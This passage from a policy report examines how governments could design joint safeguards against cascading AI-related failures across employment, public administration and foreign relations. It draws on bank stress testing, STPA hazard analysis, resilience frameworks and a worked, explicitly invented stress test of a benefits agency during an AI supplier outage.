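Lindblom's method works less well when mistakes are hard to see or reverse. An agency that stops training examiners may notice nothing for ten years and then need another ten to recover. The political scientist Yehezkel Dror replied in 1964 that small steps suit situations where present policy is mostly satisfactory and the problem changes slowly. AI is changing faster than that in some areas. Other groups can also fail to protect people, as happened when the Dutch parents went for years without anyone powerful enough to defend them.

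*Normal Accidents* (1984), which the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote in response to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argues that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In these systems, parts affect one another in ways that operators can't foresee, and failures spread before anyone can intervene. Adding a safety device can make matters worse, because it is one more part that can fail. In 1966 a reactor near Detroit partly melted after a metal plate that its designers had added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant.

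A joint system of AI safeguards could fail in a similar way. If the labour ministry, the benefits agency and the army all relied on one office to test their AI models, a mistake by that office would affect all three. Staff at all three might also check the models less carefully because they assumed the office had already done so.

Perrow's argument is stronger against adding safeguards than against loosening the connections between parts, because loosening them was one of his own remedies. A 60-day period to contest a decision before it takes effect, for example, adds little complexity and gives people time to stop an error before they lose their home or income.

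### Which problems suit which approach

A rule that targets a single risk is the better choice when a harm starts and stays mostly in one domain, people can see it soon enough to correct it, and one body has the power to fix it. Debts wrongly charged to people on benefits fit this description, and so does an automated tool whose results staff can't override, like the one used in Australian aged care. Waiting for a wider plan would only prolong such harms.

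The case for joint design is stronger when a safeguard needs something that the body responsible for it can't supply. For example, a regulator can order human review but can't by itself make employers across the economy train reviewers, and a finance ministry that taxes automation can't stop other countries from offering a lower rate. The case is also stronger when the damage would be slow to appear or hard to reverse, because corrections may come too late.

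Separate authorities can design rules jointly. Hacker and colleagues propose stronger coordination between regulatory regimes, which would let each body keep its own rules and its responsibility for them. A single rule can also weaken a link between domains. The rule for reactor operators does this by keeping their skills in use. Regulators could write it without measuring every link in society, because they only needed to notice that safe decisions depended on regular practice.

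## What safeguards designed together would contain

Bank regulation is the best-developed example of designing safeguards for a whole system. Before 2008, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank could survive its own losses. They paid much less attention to what would happen if many banks made the same bets and reacted to trouble in the same way.

Suppose ten identical banks each have $100 of assets and $92 of debt, which leaves $8 of capital to absorb losses. The rules require capital of at least 8% of assets. Each bank then loses $2 on mortgages, so its capital falls to $6, or 6.1% of its remaining $98 of assets. A bank can get back to 8% by selling $23 of assets and using the proceeds to repay debt, because $6 is 8% of the $75 of assets it has left.

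That works if only one bank sells, but if all ten sell at once, prices fall. If each bank's remaining assets lose 2% of their value, it loses another $1.50, leaving $4.50 of capital on $73.50 of assets. Its capital ratio is then 6.1% again, so all ten banks have followed the rule without becoming any safer.

### Bank rules after 2008

In a stress test, regulators invent a severe recession and work out how much each bank would lose in it. Every bank faces the same scenario, so the test can reveal exposures they share. In 2009 American regulators tested the 19 largest banks and estimated that they could lose about $600 billion over two years. Ten of them had to add a total of $75 billion in capital. The regulators set these shortfalls in dollars, so a bank couldn't meet the requirement just by selling assets.

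Regulators also introduced a countercyclical buffer, extra capital that banks build up in good years and may use in bad ones. In March 2020 the Bank of England cut this buffer from 1% of banks' risk-weighted assets to zero so that banks could keep lending during the pandemic. About 30 of the world's largest and most connected banks must hold further capital at all times because their failure would hurt many others.

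There is some good evidence that buffers work. Since 2000, Spain had made its banks set aside more in good years. Gabriel Jiménez and co-authors found in 2017 that when the financial crisis came, an extra percentage point in a bank's buffer led to 9 percentage points more credit for the firms that borrowed from it, and 6 points more employment at those firms. The evidence from 2020 is harder to interpret because, although banks kept lending, governments were guaranteeing many of the loans.

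A stress test reveals only the dangers included in its scenario. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. The Federal Reserve's main scenario the year before assumed very low rates. The bank was also not yet part of the tests.

Risk can also move to firms outside the rules. In 2024 the Bank of England published the results of a test that examined about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds together. Each firm's plan looked sound on its own, but some funds expected to borrow more from banks in a crisis than the banks planned to lend.

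### Where the comparison with AI fails

A bank's capital can absorb losses from any source, such as bad mortgages or fraud, because they are all counted in money. Protection against AI failures is much more specific to the kind of work involved, since a benefits examiner, for example, can't take over from a missile-warning analyst.

Developing experienced staff also takes much longer than creating money, which a central bank can do overnight. *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, gives an example from the start of the pandemic, when some states' unemployment benefit systems ran on COBOL, an old programming language that few younger programmers had learned. When millions of people lost their jobs, states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep the payments going. RAND also describes nuclear scientists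 who were trying to restart production of some weapons materials but could not reproduce a component from the 1970s and 1980s, and had to pay heavily to recover the skill.

Bank supervisors can demand a bank's records and stop it from paying dividends. No AI regulator has comparable legal powers across the economy. The United States has not even designated AI as critical infrastructure, as SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* points out. The extra rules for the largest banks may be the easiest part of bank regulation to copy for AI, since a few companies supply most of the leading models. The American security think tank CNAS (2026) warns that the government could lose some of its power to protect national security if one AI provider became too big to fail.

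The EU's AI Act takes the word "systemic" from finance but ties it to the capabilities of the most advanced models. That leaves out the danger in the ten-bank example, where no single bank's product was faulty. If 20 agencies rely on one ordinary model and forget how to work without it, an outage could stop all 20.

Hacker and colleagues propose four levels of assessment: a single model, several models together, a model combined with a platform, and a model built into an institution. The 20 agencies belong to the last level. Hacker and colleagues also list risks that both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act overlook, including bad interactions between AI agents and large-scale false statements by models.

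European financial law goes further than the AI Act on shared suppliers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, supervisors can directly oversee technology companies on which many banks and insurers depend. In November 2025 they named 19 companies for this oversight, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. There is no equivalent oversight of the companies that supply benefits agencies and foreign ministries.

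### Resilience frameworks for AI

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that AI models will become harder to restrict as they get cheaper to build. Training GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Society therefore also needs to reduce harm from models already in use.

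A harm from AI can be traced through five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Avoidance safeguards make the dangerous use harder or more costly, defence safeguards stop it from causing the initial harm, and remedy safeguards limit the damage afterwards. If criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff, the company could hide its staff's contact details (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails (defence), and plant false documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful (remedy).

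The framework is useful for noticing when a plan consists entirely of prevention. But it follows one harm at a time and stops at the damage, whereas in a cascade that damage starts another harm. A remedy can also start a new harm, as when a government compensates people for lost jobs in a way that makes them dependent on it.

*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) proposes a broader aim. It argues that experts disagree so much about AI's future that governments should stop waiting to see who is right and make resilience their central goal, meaning the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. The strategy covers the economy, individuals and communities, and national security, which roughly match the three domains in this report. The goal is hard to oppose because it is so general, but that also makes it little help to a minister choosing between two programmes.

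The proposal for a reserve of critical workers is more specific. It would pay for training places, give experienced staff a reason to stay, record how they do their work, and keep a pool of people who requalify regularly and take part in drills. RAND would decide who counts as critical by starting from the 55 "national critical functions" the US government has already listed. The reserve would look wasteful in most years because it would be needed only in emergencies.

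*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), applies similar thinking to power, water, transport and communications. These networks increasingly depend on AI, and AI depends on them for electricity, cooling and data connections, so a failure in either could spread to the other. As AI replaces staff, fewer people will be able to step in when something fails. The study argues for building in resilience now, because changing course will cost far more once the networks have been rebuilt around AI. It draws a comparison with utilities that began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

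Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, try to measure how ready a country is. They use indicators of three things:

- vulnerability, such as how heavily a country relies on digital services
- coping capacity, meaning what it can do straight after a shock, such as its emergency services and medical stockpiles
- adaptive capacity, meaning longer-term policies such as training more security specialists

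When the framework was tried on Australia, it was hard to tell whether the results were good or bad, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. Some data were out of date, and no cybersecurity index gave usable detail. The framework so far covers only cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks, so it has no indicators for layoffs or tension between states. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to assess how a company that deploys AI agents affects everybody else's resilience. For instance, a company adds to coping capacity if it gives customers tools to detect a failing agent quickly.

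### Mapping who controls what

None of these frameworks shows in detail how one organisation's decision affects another. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed for aircraft and other dangerous machines, comes closer. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

The analysis has four steps. First, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Second, they map the controllers and the processes each one controls. According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a controller can be an algorithm, a person or an organisation. It acts on a process and receives feedback about the results. Third, the analysts ask how each action could be unsafe. Fourth, they ask why a controller might take an unsafe action.

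Take a benefits agency that can switch off its AI supplier's model. The method gives four ways in which this action could go wrong.

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't act when it should | The agency keeps using a model that someone has tampered with |
| The controller acts when it shouldn't | The agency switches the model off although its staff can't do the work |
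| The controller acts too early or too late | The agency switches the model off after it has sent out thousands of wrong decisions |
| The action ends too soon or lasts too long | The agency switches the model back on before the supplier has repaired it |

What the second row describes could happen because managers lack feedback on how many claims their staff could handle alone. The remedy is to measure that number. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that missing feedback can also show where AI developers need outside scrutiny. Feedback was missing in Robodebt too, because tribunal rulings did not reach the officials who could have stopped the scheme.

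*STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System* applies the method to the whole AI economy, covering 14 types of controller and 65 unsafe actions. It finds that companies can put a new model to work within weeks, while labour ministries get their figures quarterly or yearly and take years to change training programmes. It therefore proposes support that starts automatically when a fast-moving indicator crosses a threshold. It also points out that competition authorities mainly review mergers, but AI companies can gain control of computing power through long exclusive contracts, which merger reviews don't cover.

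A map of this size has the weakness Lindblom saw in grand plans. It shows where harm could travel but not how much would, and whoever draws it may leave out an important controller. The method is more convincing on a smaller scale. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) applies it to individual algorithms in public registers, where governments list the systems they use. Someone can then check each map with the people who run that system.

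### A worked stress test

Kolasky, in *From Code to Concrete*, calls for stress tests of the infrastructure behind AI, to make sure one failure doesn't spread. RAND already runs "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants act as the US president's most senior security advisers. The following test, in which all the numbers are invented, adds layoffs and a benefits agency.

A stress test should be harsher than forecasts. One test could assume that a country has 10 million office workers, and that AI and a weak economy together eliminate 100,000 of their jobs every month for six months, a total of 6%. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* cites a projection that AI will displace 6–7% of all American workers, though not within six months.

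At the start of the fourth month, the country quarrels with the state where its government's main AI supplier is based. That state suspends the supplier's service for three months. The benefits agency, the tax authority and the foreign ministry all use the service.

The benefits agency normally receives 100,000 claims a month, and the layoffs double this to 200,000. Its 1,000 caseworkers can each handle 250 claims a month with the AI model but only 80 without it. The layoffs alone would cause no backlog, because the agency could handle 250,000 claims a month with the model. The three-month outage alone would leave it 20,000 claims short each month, or 60,000 in total. With both, it falls 120,000 short each month, or 360,000 in total. Because the two shocks compound, a labour ministry that tested only the layoffs, or a technology office that tested only the outage, would miss most of the backlog.

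The agency has two fallbacks. It can use a simpler procedure, which pays a fixed amount after a few basic checks and lets each caseworker handle 150 claims. It can also call up 400 retired civil servants, who need two months to refresh their training.

| Response | Claims handled per month during the outage | Backlog after three months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80,000 | 360,000 |
| Reserve only | 112,000 | 264,000 |
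| Simpler procedure only | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Both | 210,000 | 0 |
| Both, but the tax authority takes half the reserve | 180,000 | 60,000 |

The last row shows the sort of problem that only a joint test would find. The tax authority's emergency plan relies on 200 of the same retired civil servants. As with the funds in the Bank of England's test, each body's plan works only if the other isn't using its own plan at the same time.

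The simpler procedure has its own danger. The Dutch tax authority also paid first and checked later, then demanded ruinous repayments. The law should therefore limit in advance how much the agency can reclaim from people who made honest mistakes.

Each domain needs an indicator, a threshold and a body that must act.

| Domain | Indicator | Threshold | Who acts | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Office jobs in monthly payroll tax records | A fall of 1% in a month | Labour ministry | Longer unemployment benefits, and a notice to call up the reserve |
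| Organisational decisions | Share of expected claims that staff could handle without the supplier, measured in a drill | Below 100% | Benefits agency | Simpler procedure and reserve staff |
| Relations between states | Share of urgent warnings that someone has checked without the supplier's model | Below 100% | Foreign ministry | Analysts read the original reports, and officials telephone the other government before any step they can't reverse |

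The payroll figure crosses its threshold at the end of the first month, so the reserve is ready at the end of the third, just before the outage. If the government relied on quarterly figures published two months after the quarter ends, it would not see the fall until the end of the fifth month. The reserve would then be ready at the end of the seventh, a month after the outage ended with 150,000 people waiting.

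Automatic thresholds also produce false alarms. In 2019 the American economist Claudia Sahm proposed automatic payments to households whenever the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. The rule had matched past recessions well, but in 2024 it signalled one that did not come. An unnecessary call-up costs some wages and is easy to reverse, so a sensitive threshold makes sense for the reserve. Such a threshold would be a poor idea for anything another state might see as hostile.

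A ban on the supplier on security grounds is the one measure the government must not take without the others. If the defence ministry feared sabotage and ordered every agency to stop using the model at the start of the second month, the benefits agency would have only the simpler procedure until the reserve arrived, and 100,000 people would be waiting after two months. The ministry would have caused an outage before the foreign government did. But waiting is also dangerous if the fear is well founded. The defence ministry could therefore drop the model from its own systems at once and cut the model's access to secret data everywhere, while the benefits agency kept using it for routine claims until the reserve was ready.

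### What companies disclose about their preparedness

In a real test, the hardest figure to obtain would be how much work an organisation could do without AI. Dependence is already common. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that more than 90% of US federal workers use AI or plan to, but that figure doesn't measure how many could manage without it. According to RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure*, there is still no widely adopted way to assess how AI affects the resilience of essential services. RAND Europe and the UK's AI Security Institute are developing a method that separates how much an organisation uses AI, what makes that use fragile, and how well the organisation has prepared.

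ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* reports that more than 50 experts could not agree on a definition of AI resilience. Some took it to mean restoring data after an AI agent had deleted it, and others took it to mean not depending on a single supplier.

Company reports give a first impression of how much firms are willing to say about AI risks. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the top 100 companies, 32% acknowledged none, as did an estimated 62% of the top 1,000.

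Companies' annual reports rarely mention the risks that cross domains. Among the top 100 companies, 41% acknowledged discrimination by AI and 35% acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, but only 6% mentioned overreliance on AI and 3% mentioned inequality or unemployment. None mentioned the concentration of power or the dangers of an AI race, although experts had rated both among the most severe risks. Almost any company using AI could become overreliant on it, whereas a supermarket, for example, has little reason to discuss an AI race. When a company does not mention overreliance, outsiders cannot tell whether it has a fallback.

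Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify 9,821 annual reports from UK-listed companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. However, only 4.3% of the 2025 reports described how the harm would happen and gave concrete controls or targets. Risks to the workforce appeared in 8.5% of reports and risks from suppliers in 12.2%. In the energy sector, where a failure could spread furthest, 80% of reports did not mention AI risk.

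These reports would not be enough to find a shared supplier. Companies named Microsoft most often as their AI supplier, in 98 of the 2025 reports, but fewer than one report in five named or mentioned any outside supplier. A regulator could not tell from them how many companies would stop working on the same day if a shared supplier failed.

The amount a company discloses does not prove how prepared it is. Companies may keep quiet to avoid lawsuits or to hide weaknesses from attackers. Jaworski and Sutton also had only one person label the passages they used to check the model, and that person and the model often disagreed about the type of risk. Mandatory reporting might still help. Saeri and colleagues cite a study in which British companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European companies after they had to publish their emissions. Emissions are easier to count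 than preparedness, so a reporting rule for AI would probably need to require something equally concrete, such as the date and result of the last drill without the AI system.

### Who could coordinate?

Someone has to compare the plans, and no existing ministry covers employment, public administration and foreign policy together. A single powerful office could compare them quickly. But an office that could see everyone's payroll records, stop their benefits and direct the response to a foreign crisis would be well placed to punish opponents. It could bring about the concentration of power that Bales and others fear.

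A council with little power has the opposite weakness. After 2008 the United States set up a council of financial regulators that could place large non-bank firms under stricter supervision. It chose four. A court overturned the designation of one, the insurer MetLife, in 2016, and the council had released the other three by the end of 2018. The European Systemic Risk Board can't give orders either, but the authorities it addresses must follow its recommendations or justify their inaction to the board and the EU's institutions.

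A version of the European model seems the most promising for AI. A council could have the right to collect data from agencies and their suppliers, run the joint test, and require an answer to its findings within a fixed time. The ministries would still make their own decisions, so that no one could both declare an emergency and control the payments. Parliament would approve the thresholds in advance, and any emergency powers would lapse after, say, 90 days unless it voted to renew them.

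The need for secrecy would make this harder than in banking. If the council published a finding that an agency can handle only 40% of its work without AI, a rival would know where to attack. The council could publish which bodies had failed and their deadlines for improvement, and give the details to a parliamentary committee and an independent auditor. Withholding the details from the public would remove some of the pressure that makes bank stress tests effective.

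Rivalry could help the council, however. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, uses scenarios to argue that a country that recovers better from AI accidents will keep more of AI's benefits, and that even modest advantages could add up to a decisive lead. Governments that accept this argument have a selfish reason to pay for drills and reserves, and they can start without an agreement with a rival.

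Work on these safeguards can begin without a national council. RAND suggests that states and cities run pilot programmes, starting by recording how their critical work gets done and which skills it requires. A city could test its benefits office by switching off the AI system for a day and counting the claims staff complete.
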